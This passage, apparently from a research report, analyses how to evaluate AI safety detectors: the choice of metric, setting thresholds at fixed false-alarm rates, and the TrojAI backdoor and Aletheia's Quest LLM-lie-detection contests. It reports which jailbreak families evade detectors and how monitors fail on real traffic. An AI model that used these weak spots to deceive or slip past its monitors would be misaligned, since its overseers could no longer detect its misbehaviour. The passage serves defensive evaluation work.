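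This ratio depends on the detector's F1. It is 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9, 3 at 0.5 and 19 at 0.1. Hand's objection to AUC, that it uses different costs for different detectors, applies to F1 too. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, reach the same result from the threshold. They show that a calibrated detector maximises F1 by flagging every item whose probability of being bad is above half the detector's best achievable F1. So an item with a 10% chance of being bad might be flagged in one batch and ignored in another, only because the other items are different. A detector with no information maximises F1 by flagging everything.

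Collot and colleagues consider the sensitive judge the right choice because they use judges for a different purpose, which is to compare how often different AI models misbehave. If the true rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the rates measured by a judge differ by

$$\Delta y = (\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate})\,\Delta x.$$

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In 100,000 simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

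However, the simulated models misbehaved in 1% to 50% of cases, and J doesn't account for the noise that false alarms add. In the 100,000-transcript example, detector A catches 60% of bad transcripts and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while B catches 95% and falsely flags 10%. B has the higher J, but to distinguish a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of transcripts from one that misbehaves in 0.2%, an evaluator would need about 24 times as many transcripts with B as with A for an equally clear result. Balanced accuracy can therefore be the wrong choice for rare behaviour, even for the purpose that Collot and colleagues have in mind.

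Precision and recall among the top $K$ items are based on a quota instead of a cost ratio. On a given test set, the two always rank detectors in the same order, because both are the number of bad items in the top $K$ divided by a constant. Detectors do well on them if their highest scores are reliable, and the ranking below the cut has no effect. $K$ should be the same share of the test set as the quota is of real traffic. If reviewers read 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts a day, they read the top 1%, so $K$ should be 50 for a test set of 5,000 transcripts.

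The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate ignores false alarms up to the limit and rules out any beyond it. Suppose a third detector catches 61% of bad transcripts and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. With a limit of 1%, it beats detector A, even though among 100,000 transcripts it catches only one more bad transcript and raises about 900 more false alarms. An operator who cares about false alarms below the limit should weigh them directly against missed transcripts.

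The table applies each metric to A and B, with one bad transcript per 1,000.

| Metric | Assumed cost ratio or quota | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | A |
| Balanced accuracy | 999 | B |
| F1 | About 3 for A, 106 for B | A |
| Precision or recall in the top $K$ | Exactly $K$ reviews | A up to about 6,600 reviews, then B |
| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | False alarms free within the budget | A for budgets from 0.1% to just below 10%, then B |

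### The same detector at different base rates

Detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when only the mix of bad and harmless items changes. Precision and F1 don't. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at any base rate. With a detection rate of $d$ and a false-alarm rate of $a$,

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+a(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{F1}=\frac{2d\pi}{d\pi+a(1-\pi)+\pi}.$$

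| Base rate | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.75 | 90.5% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 98.5% | 0.75 | 51.4% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 85.8% | 0.71 | 8.8% | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

B has the higher F1 if more than about 14% of the items are bad, and otherwise A does. Balanced accuracy is 80% for A and 92.5% for B in every row. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could choose the base rate at which a favoured detector scores best.

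A classifier with very good detection and false-alarm rates can still have poor precision when positives are rare. In an example from Hand and colleagues, a fraud detector catches 99% of fraudulent transactions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the detector's flags are false.

Some researchers discard bad items until the test set has the same base rate as real traffic. Brabec and colleagues advise against this, because it leaves fewer bad items for measuring the detection rate. They recommend keeping all the items, measuring the detection and false-alarm rates as precisely as possible, and then calculating precision from those rates and the real base rate.

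The false-alarm rate usually takes the most data to estimate. Suppose a detector with A's detection rate raises five false alarms on 5,000 harmless transcripts. Its measured false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, its precision could therefore be from about 20% to 65%.

### Setting the threshold

A fair test at a fixed false-alarm rate has four steps:

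1. Choose the budget before seeing any results.
2. Score harmless items that are in neither the training data nor the test set, and use them to set the threshold.
3. Freeze the threshold and run the detector on the test set.
4. Report the detection rate beside the false-alarm rate that the frozen threshold gave on the test set.

*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated text about disasters, derives thresholds from one dataset and applies them unchanged to another. If no threshold meets the false-alarm limit, it reports the threshold as undefined.

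In the second step, choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the harmless items in the sample can still leave the true false-alarm rate above 5%, because the sample's 5% point is as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. An operator who wants to be confident of staying within the budget has to set the threshold higher.

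The safest threshold that a sample can provide is its highest harmless score. Let $\alpha$ be the budget, and let $t$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold will be too low only if every one of the $n$ sampled scores is below $t$. For independent items, the probability of that is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep it at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

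| False-alarm budget | Harmless items for 95% confidence | Harmless items for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below a chosen limit, the number of harmless test cases must be roughly three divided by that limit, even if the monitor flags none of them. A 10% limit therefore requires about 30 harmless cases, and Gao's web-browsing monitor had only 23.

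These are minimum numbers, and they waste much of the budget. With 299 harmless items, the threshold at the highest score has an average false-alarm rate of only 0.33%, so the detector misses attacks it could have caught at 1%. With more data, the operator can go further down the list. The method of Tong and colleagues leaves as many harmless scores above the threshold as it safely can, which is the largest number $r$ for which

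$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\delta.$$

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, we can set the threshold as low as the fifth-highest score among 1,000 harmless items, which leaves four items (0.4%) above it. With 10,000 harmless items, up to 83 (0.83%) can score above the threshold.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a biosecurity screen for genome designs, reports a detection rate of 72% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold was set on 362 harmless items, so it depended on about four of them, and the paper warns that such thresholds are unstable. By the formula above, a threshold at the fourth-highest score would have about an even chance of exceeding the 1% budget, and only a threshold at the highest score would give 95% confidence of staying within it.

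The test set needs enough harmless items too. Ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless items is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Researchers should also count false alarms directly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked published results for text-similarity guardrails. The original code estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds on the ROC curve. For one detector, it gave a false-alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but a direct count found 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. Counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of 21 cases but did not change AUC.

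### What counts as one alarm

A monitor may score every step of an agent's run, while a reviewer reads the whole run if any step raises an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of $p$ per step and $m$ independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

| Steps in a run | Harmless runs with a false alarm, at 5% per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
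| 20 | 64% |

Steps in the same run are rarely independent. If a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step flags either every step of a run or none, the rate per run is also 5%. If it never flags two steps in the same run, the rate per ten-step run is 50%. An operator therefore can't work out from the per-step rate alone how many runs reviewers will have to read, even with unlimited test data.

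The solution is to decide whether an alarm refers to a step or a run before setting the threshold. If it refers to a run, the developer can score each harmless run by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold from those scores. A 5% false-alarm budget then requires 59 independent harmless runs, but the steps within a run don't have to be independent. Setting the threshold from single steps would mean aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 0.51% per step in ten-step runs, and would work only if the steps were independent.

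The unit also affects detection, because a monitor with ten chances to detect a bad run will catch a larger share of bad runs than its detection rate per step suggests. Organisers therefore shouldn't compare rates per step with rates per run. The number of steps in test runs must also match deployment, since a threshold set on ten-step runs will raise more false alarms on 50-step runs.

### When a threshold moves to real traffic

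The sample-size formula assumes that real traffic resembles the harmless data used to set the threshold. The overshoot that Tehabsim and colleagues found on real users' prompts shows how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its target when this assumption fails. They set their curated thresholds on only 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions. For comparison, they also set thresholds on real users' prompts from ToxicChat and measured false alarms on other ToxicChat prompts. Besides the four detectors that use an LLM's internals, they tested a simpler one based on perplexity, a measure of how unusual a prompt's text is.

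The table shows their results for Llama-2, one of the four LLMs. Detection rates are averages over twelve families of jailbreak.

| Detector | False alarms on real users, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, real-user threshold (5%) | Detection, real-user threshold (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
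| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

With curated thresholds, MTK seems to be the best detector, but it flags almost a quarter of harmless prompts from real users. At a 1% false-alarm budget on real traffic, it comes fourth, behind the perplexity detector. MTK's AUC is much higher (0.935 against 0.574), so AUC ranks these two detectors in the wrong order for a strict budget.

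Some of the overshoot is due to chance, because 200 prompts are too few to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate precisely. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that rates of up to about 9% would be unsurprising, which could explain the results for GradSafe and HiddenDetect on Llama-2 but not the other three. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real-user prompts, the false-alarm rate was lower, so much of the overshoot came from the type of prompt. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, thresholds set on curated prompts gave false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and LLM.

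Thresholds set on real-user prompts brought false alarms close to 5%, but some attacks then went almost undetected. These are MTK's detection rates for four of the twelve families:

| Jailbreak family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
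| Mean of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK had the highest mean detection rate but caught only one of 500 SAA prompts, despite an AUC of 0.918 for that family. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and LLM, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. At the 1% budget, no internal detector had a mean detection rate above 41.6%. An attacker who knows which family gets through can use that family alone, so organisers should report the detection rate for the worst family as well as the mean.

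A detection rate reported at a single threshold can also change sharply if the threshold moves slightly. For SAA on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms on 500 harmless prompts. Reporting the detection rate at slightly higher and lower false-alarm rates would reveal such a jump.

These results come from published attacks that weren't designed to fool the detectors, so they may overstate how well the detectors catch attackers who try to evade them. The results also don't reliably show which detector is best in general, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and had to adapt GradSafe for three of the LLMs.

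Thresholds can also stop giving the intended false-alarm rate when the traffic stays the same but the LLM changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and their thresholds, which were set for a 1% false-alarm rate, then replaced the LLM with an updated version. In 10 of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests.

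These real updates shifted the scores but left the ranking almost intact, whereas in Sahoo and colleagues' simulated update the detector lost its ability to rank comments. A shift in scores is much easier to repair. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report the repair in detail, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target. Operators should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again after every update, which requires harmless prompts but no new attacks.

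### How thresholded scores mislead

Choosing the threshold on the test set makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a useless detector assigns random scores to 50 bad and 50 harmless items. Its true balanced accuracy is 50%, but its measured balanced accuracy at the best threshold for those 100 items will average about 56%. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the bigger problem is that the rate measured on the test set will always be within the budget, so an overshoot like MTK's would go unnoticed. Collot and colleagues recommend tuning thresholds on labelled data separate from the test set.

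Other settings can have the same effect. MTK's results depend on a random seed, which determines the example prompts it uses for comparison, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues ran it with 50 seeds and found that the released seed had the best average AUC on three LLMs and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose that seed. Either way, an organiser should ask for results from several seeds.

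Tied scores usually make a detector look worse at a strict false-alarm limit. If many harmless texts share the top score, a threshold must flag either all of them or none. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked an LLM to label texts as safe or unsafe and state its confidence from 0 to 100, then compared these stated scores with the probabilities the model gave to the two labels. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, but without written reasoning, the average detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 10.0% for stated confidence and 30.6% for label probabilities. On one dataset, the rates were 0% and 94.9%.

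Ties can also inflate a detector's measured detection rate if the organiser handles them badly. Detector B gives the same score to every transcript it marks as suspicious, including 10% of harmless ones. It can't flag any of them without exceeding a 1% false-alarm budget, so its detection rate at that budget is 0%. Drawing a straight line between the points on its ROC curve would give 9.5%, but B could reach that only by flagging a random tenth of the suspicious transcripts. Flagging scores equal to the threshold, instead of only those above it, would raise the false-alarm rate to 10%. Organisers should fix the rule for ties in advance and measure the detection and false-alarm rates it produces.

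A detector looks better if the organiser leaves out its abstentions. Suppose a detector abstains on 30 of 100 bad items and catches 63 of the other 70. Its detection rate is 90% without the abstentions, but 63% if the system lets those items through. Counting abstentions as harmless also lowers the false-alarm rate, and a detector that abstains on everything would stay within any false-alarm budget. Gao therefore refused to count the web-browsing monitor's zero false alarms as a success. An abstention should be scored by what the system then does with the item. It is a miss if the system lets a bad item through, and an alarm if the system sends the item to a reviewer.

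A change to a detector can also improve its detection of the attacks being scored while worsening its detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of MTK's harmful example prompts with ones resembling SAA attacks, and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A contest that tested only SAA would record the gain on Llama-3 but not the drop in the other families.

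If a classifier is scored at only one fixed threshold, its developer can replace every score with 0 or 1 without lowering the measured performance, but the operator can then no longer move along the ROC curve by changing the threshold. Scoring at two or more false-alarm budgets removes most of the incentive to do this.

### The case for scoring at a threshold

A thresholded metric tests the decision the operator will make, including the choice of threshold. Hand and colleagues point out that AUC and other averages over thresholds can rank classifiers in an order that doesn't hold at the particular threshold someone adopts. An operator watching AUC would also have missed a fifteenfold rise in false alarms from Shire and Kim's probes.

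However, a thresholded metric is useful only if its threshold is well chosen. Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning generally raised safety classifiers' accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. But at that threshold, the fine-tuned classifier that used reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. Both accuracy and the detection rate at 1% false alarms are thresholded metrics, but only the second measures performance at a false-alarm rate that a service with mostly harmless users could accept.

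Thresholded metrics also work without scores. Many LLM judges and human reviewers give only a verdict, which is enough to calculate a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. An organiser can compare one of them with a detector that does give scores by setting the detector's threshold to match the judge's or reviewer's false-alarm rate.

If the operator has a maximum false-alarm rate but no cost ratio or review quota, the detection rate at that maximum is the natural choice. If the maximum is uncertain, detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% are much more informative than F1 at a single threshold, as long as there are at least 2,995 independent harmless items to set the 0.1% threshold.

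## What happened when detection contests chose or changed their metric

Two contests for AI safety detectors changed their metric partway through. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoored models, started with log loss and later moved to AUC. Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest in July 2026, ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then by AUC. Comparing results before and after each change doesn't isolate the effect of the metric, because the teams' methods changed too, and in TrojAI so did the models they had to inspect. But some entries have scores on both metrics, so we can check how much the ranking depended on the choice.

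### TrojAI under log loss

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began the TrojAI programme in 2020. Teams developed their detectors on a public set of models labelled clean or backdoored, then sent the detectors to NIST, which ran them on hidden test models. About half of all the models in the programme had backdoors. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout set, to check for this.

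To beat an early round, a team had to get its log loss below 0.3465, half the 0.693 that comes from always answering 50%. A log loss of $L$ means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true labels is $e^{-L}$, which is 71% at this threshold. The detector from an earlier section that is right 89% of the time and always states 0.89 has a log loss of almost exactly 0.3465.

Calibration could therefore decide whether a detector passed. A detector that is right 95% of the time and always assigns 0.9999 probability to its answer has a log loss of 0.461 and fails. A detector that is right only 90% of the time but always assigns 0.90 has a log loss of 0.325 and passes. Capping the first detector's confidence at 0.99 would reduce its loss to 0.240, so it would pass too.

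The calibration and clipping that Reese and colleagues describe were therefore very probably a response to log loss, since AUC rewards neither. It is much less clear whether the detectors would have been better at finding backdoors if the teams had spent that time differently.

Reese and colleagues also complain that log loss encouraged predictions closer to 0.5. But log loss is proper, so moving a prediction toward 0.5 improves the score on average only if the original probability was too extreme and needed correcting.

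### Did the metric change who won?

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives both metrics for five entries that had met the mark on the test set. These are their results on the holdout set of 100 models:

| Entry | Log loss (95% margin) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first entry | 0.225 (±0.098) | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, second entry | 0.233 (±0.083) | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 (±0.117) | 0.920 |
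| trojaicy | 0.399 (±0.123) | 0.8950 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 (±0.127) | 0.8946 |

AUC puts the entries in the same order as log loss, so it would have picked the same winner.

The entries' probabilities also seem to have been reasonable by this stage. If a detector is calibrated and its log-odds follow two normal curves of equal width, one for clean models and one for backdoored ones, its log loss will be about 0.22 at an AUC of 0.97, 0.36 at 0.92 and 0.41 at 0.895. Perspecta's log loss was lower than such a detector's would be at the same AUC, and the other four entries were within about 0.01 of the calibrated value. The two entries that missed the target probably did so because they separated clean and backdoored models less well, not because their probabilities were bad.

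However, NIST ran only detectors that had already met the log loss target, which makes the two metrics more likely to agree. A detector that ranked examples very well but gave poor probabilities could not appear in the table.

### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

Two of the five entries met the mark on the test set but missed it on the holdout set. NIST pointed to the entries that passed both and concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, but 100 models are too few to tell whether they had. Only the IceTorch entries beat the mark by more than their margin of error, and the two entries that failed missed it by much less than theirs. Some decline was also likely because NIST had picked entries that did well on the test set.

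Reese and colleagues looked more closely at round 4, which used image classifiers. After a poor first attempt, a team called Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three entries that scored very well on the public training models but badly on both hidden sets. Its next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. The team had overfitted the public data and then partly corrected this. In the examples that Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the test set were not much better than those on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have helped teams tune their detectors to the hidden test models.

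Transfer between rounds was a bigger problem. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the image classifiers from all three rounds. ARM-UCSD's detectors did well on the round 3 models but poorly on those from rounds 2 and 4. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's round 2 detectors did well on round 2, poorly on round 4, and only a little better on round 3. The team's round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and fairly well on round 3.

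The backdoors and the models changed between rounds, so the poor transfer should not be blamed on log loss. The teams had also seen more kinds of model by round 4, which may explain why some detectors transferred better.

Using log loss limits what we can learn from this comparison. A high loss on another round could mean that a detector no longer separated the models, or only that it needed recalibrating. Reporting AUC for the same runs would have shown which.

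### Why TrojAI moved to AUC

Reese and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. They wanted to measure how well detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones, without penalising uncalibrated probabilities. They also objected that an accurate detector with a few large errors could do worse on log loss than a less accurate one with smaller errors.

Both points are correct, as the 95%-accurate detector above shows. But they favor AUC only if the probabilities don't matter or somebody else will calibrate the detector before using it.

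It is also unclear how complete the change was. Reese and colleagues call AUC the new primary metric in their evaluation chapter, but say in their conclusions that the programme switched its focus to both log loss and AUC.

The switch from log loss to AUC probably came after January 2022. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, used log loss to pick each team's best entry when the archive already went up to round 9, which used models from that month. By July 2024, analysts were using AUC instead.

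IARPA also extended the programme in 2022, adding new kinds of AI model and the task of removing backdoors. To encourage detectors that worked more generally, NIST cut the number of public training models from 1,000 in the first round to 11 and 12 in two of the 2024 LLM rounds. A team can hardly calibrate a detector with a dozen labelled models, so its log loss would have depended heavily on its guess about how confident to be. This is probably a better argument for AUC than the two official ones, although Reese and colleagues don't make it.

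The smaller training sets mean we can't compare scores from before and after the change to see whether AUC led to better detectors. The models were also different, and teams had years to improve their methods.

### What TrojAI gained and lost

The main gain was that a team could get credit for a new way of finding backdoors before working out how to turn its scores into probabilities. This is useful in a research programme, where another team or a later project can do the calibration.

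The loss matters more to the organisations TrojAI was meant to help, which get models from outside suppliers and want to check them. Such an organisation may have only one model to check, and with no others to rank it against, it needs a probability or a threshold. Unlike AUC, log loss gave teams a reason to provide a usable probability, at least for a test set where half the models had backdoors.

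For a study of what makes backdoors hard to find, NIST's analysts kept only detectors that had a log loss below 0.5, had an AUC of at least 0.85, and could process more than half of the models in the round. They used both metrics to exclude detectors that did well on one and badly on the other. The third condition is worth copying, because a detector that fails to run on difficult models can otherwise look better than one that attempts them all.

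AUC also failed to separate the best detectors in at least one round. In the April 2024 round, where the task was to find backdoors in LLMs, four teams tied with a perfect AUC of 1.0 on 12 test models. Log loss could have ranked them, though with so few models the ranking might have reflected luck.

Those perfect scores came from the official test set, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers on the evaluation team later tried the four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case performance fell to about the level of random guessing. In a 2023 round on question-answering models, the same kind of test lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Both tests used AUC, so the difference between the two rounds must come from the models or the detectors.

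Neither log loss nor AUC measured detection at a low false-alarm rate, even though Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a persistent problem. NIST would have struggled to measure this with its test sets. The largest had 504 models, about 250 of them clean if half had backdoors, as was usual. If a detector raised no false alarms on 250 clean models, NIST could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 1.2%. Combining the test and holdout sets would have halved that limit.

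### Aletheia's Quest

In Aletheia's Quest, a contest with a $50,000 prize pool, teams built detectors for lies told by LLMs. The organisers were Cadenza Labs, which studies lie detection, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to large models. A reply counted as a lie if the model stated something it believed to be false, judging by what it said consistently when it had no reason to lie.

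Most of what we know about the contest's progress comes from EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month and lost first place on the last day. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's internal activations. For each reply, a detector gave a suspicion score and a yes-or-no decision, so the organisers could calculate AUC from the scores and balanced accuracy from the decisions.

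The public leaderboard used two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with lies from three families of LLM. It ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then by AUC. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the contest's web page, had announced before the start that the final ranking would use the average AUC over hidden datasets. So teams that cared mainly about the final prizes had a reason to improve their AUC all along, although there were also weekly prizes for the leaders.

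### Good rankings with bad thresholds

EleutherAI's tables show that AUC and balanced accuracy can differ widely. The best of the organisers' simple baseline detectors, which asked an LLM to judge each conversation, had an average AUC of 0.961 on Iris but a balanced accuracy of only 82.1%. A probe listed as "dyl" had an AUC of 0.854 on lies from Qwen, one of the three model families. Its balanced accuracy on them was exactly 50%, most likely because it put every reply on the same side of its threshold.

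We can work out how much of this gap was due to the thresholds. Let $J$ be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any threshold. At a false-alarm rate of $u$, the detection rate can then be at most $u+J$, and it can never exceed 1. The area under that ceiling is

$$\frac12+J-\frac{J^2}{2},$$

so AUC can't be higher than this. Balanced accuracy at the best threshold is $(1+J)/2$, and rearranging gives

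$$\text{best balanced accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2}}.$$

The table applies this to seven baseline results on Iris.

| Baseline and suspect model | AUC | Actual balanced accuracy | Guaranteed at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Nemotron | 0.970 | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| LLM judge, Qwen | 0.964 | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| LLM judge, Gemma | 0.949 | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| Follow-up probe, Qwen | 0.989 | 81.8% | 92.6% |
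| Mean probe, Qwen | 0.950 | 63.5% | 84.2% |
| Mean probe, Gemma | 0.812 | 56.0% | 69.3% |
| "dyl" probe, Qwen | 0.854 | 50.0% | 73.0% |

In every row, a better threshold would have raised balanced accuracy without any change to the scores. The "dyl" probe would have gained at least 23 percentage points. These figures use the best threshold picked after seeing the answers, so a threshold chosen on other data would usually do somewhat worse.

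Such a detector deserves a good score only if its users can set a new threshold for each suspect model. In that case, AUC gives a fairer picture of the "dyl" probe than balanced accuracy does. If they have to use the threshold it came with, the probe is useless, as its balanced accuracy of 50% shows.

The same problem affected much stronger detectors. EleutherAI's final black-box entry had an AUC of 0.923 on the Nemotron lies in Notus. That guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 80.4% at some threshold, but the entry reached only 76.2%.

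Despite these gaps, the two metrics ranked the detectors almost identically. EleutherAI reports both averages for eight detectors, two of its own and six baselines. AUC and balanced accuracy put the detectors in the same order in 27 of the 28 possible pairs. In the remaining pair, the mean probe has a higher AUC than the follow-up probe (0.644 against 0.632) but a lower balanced accuracy (53.8% against 55.5%).

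### What the switch changed

The clearest effect was on Iris. The same answers from the LLM judge were 18 percentage points short of a perfect score under balanced accuracy but only 4 points short under AUC. EleutherAI therefore argued that this baseline had practically solved the dataset before the contest began. After the switch, Iris could do little to separate the leading teams, and the ranking depended mostly on Notus.

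Iris was probably also an easy dataset. Many of the lies in the contest were false statements about well-known facts, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge that knows the facts can catch these without understanding the suspect model. Harder data would have left more room for the teams' AUCs to differ.

The switch also makes the teams' progress easy to misread. EleutherAI reports a balanced accuracy of 0.890 in week three and an AUC of 0.945 in week four. Its final white-box entry has the same two scores in the tables, so the entry probably didn't change between those weeks.

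EleutherAI also describes its main rival, SAIN, as "jumping to around 0.90 AUROC" in week four, from a balanced accuracy of 0.833. The change of metric alone could explain the jump. EleutherAI's final black-box entry had a balanced accuracy of 0.832 and an AUC of 0.926, so a detector with SAIN's earlier balanced accuracy could easily have an AUC of 0.90.

SAIN's later rise was a real improvement, because it happened under one metric. On the last day, SAIN reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the white-box track and 0.95 on the black-box track, overtaking EleutherAI on both. EleutherAI later learned that SAIN had fine-tuned a model for the task and put a lot of work into its prompts, which explains the rise better than the change of metric does.

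The number of teams on the leaderboard also grew around the time of the switch, from three in the first week to 19 by the fourth. The change to AUC may not have attracted them, because the deadline was close and some teams may have been holding back strong entries until then.

There is little sign that the switch to AUC changed what EleutherAI built. In week two, while the leaderboard still used balanced accuracy, EleutherAI already had an entry with average AUCs of 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. Its final white-box entry had 0.987 and 0.903. Late in the contest, EleutherAI found that entries only a few thousandths apart in AUC could behave very differently on unfamiliar lies. In response, it built its own test of 6,168 examples from 28 sources, because validation scores were close to the maximum and the final data were hidden.

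### The hidden test sets

The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared their detectors with the 30 published entries after the contest. They couldn't run two of the datasets, so they recalculated each entry's average over the other eight. The best entry had an average AUC of 0.868, well below the 0.97 that led the public leaderboard. Both figures are AUCs, so the drop must come from the data or from differences between the entries.

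The average also hides one dataset on which the entries did poorly. The best white-box AUC was only 0.610 on lies from the social deduction game *Blood on the Clocktower*, compared with 0.865 to 0.992 on the other seven datasets. Someone who needs to catch lies in long games or negotiations would learn more from the 0.610 than from the average.

Small technical choices could move a detector a long way up the ranking. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors measures how closely a model's internal activations align with its activations when role-playing deceptive characters. It would have come 11th if it ignored the suspect model's written reasoning and 3rd if it included it. A simple probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, would have come 5th with an average AUC of 0.784. In EleutherAI's tables, the baseline white-box probes had average AUCs between 0.565 and 0.644 on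 the validation data. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes and the suspect models differed, but it suggests that the validation sets were a poor guide to how probes would do in the final.

AUC also didn't measure how many lies the detectors would catch with few false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues measured this for their own detectors on Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of lies by LLMs. The table gives results for the role-play detector when its threshold was set to flag 1% or 10% of the honest replies in each dataset.

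| Suspect model | Average AUC | Lies caught, 1% false alarms | Lies caught, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.899 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma | 0.900 | 43% | 78% |
| Mistral | 0.762 | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen | 0.441 | 2% | 14% |

None of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies in any of the four models at the 1% false positive rate. This test was generous, because it set a new threshold for each dataset using that dataset's own honest replies. With a threshold based on ordinary instructions instead, one probe flagged none of the lies in which a model claimed not to know the answer to a hazardous question, even though it ranked those lies well.

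The organisers of Aletheia's Quest could have measured something similar. Their ten hidden datasets had between 48 and 200 honest replies each, too few to test a 1% false-alarm limit on any single dataset, but eight had at least the 59 needed to test a 5% limit. The ten together had 1,198, enough to test a single threshold at 1%. Using one threshold for all ten would also have shown whether scores were comparable across datasets, which can't be checked from an average of separate AUCs.

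### Deepfakes and other contests

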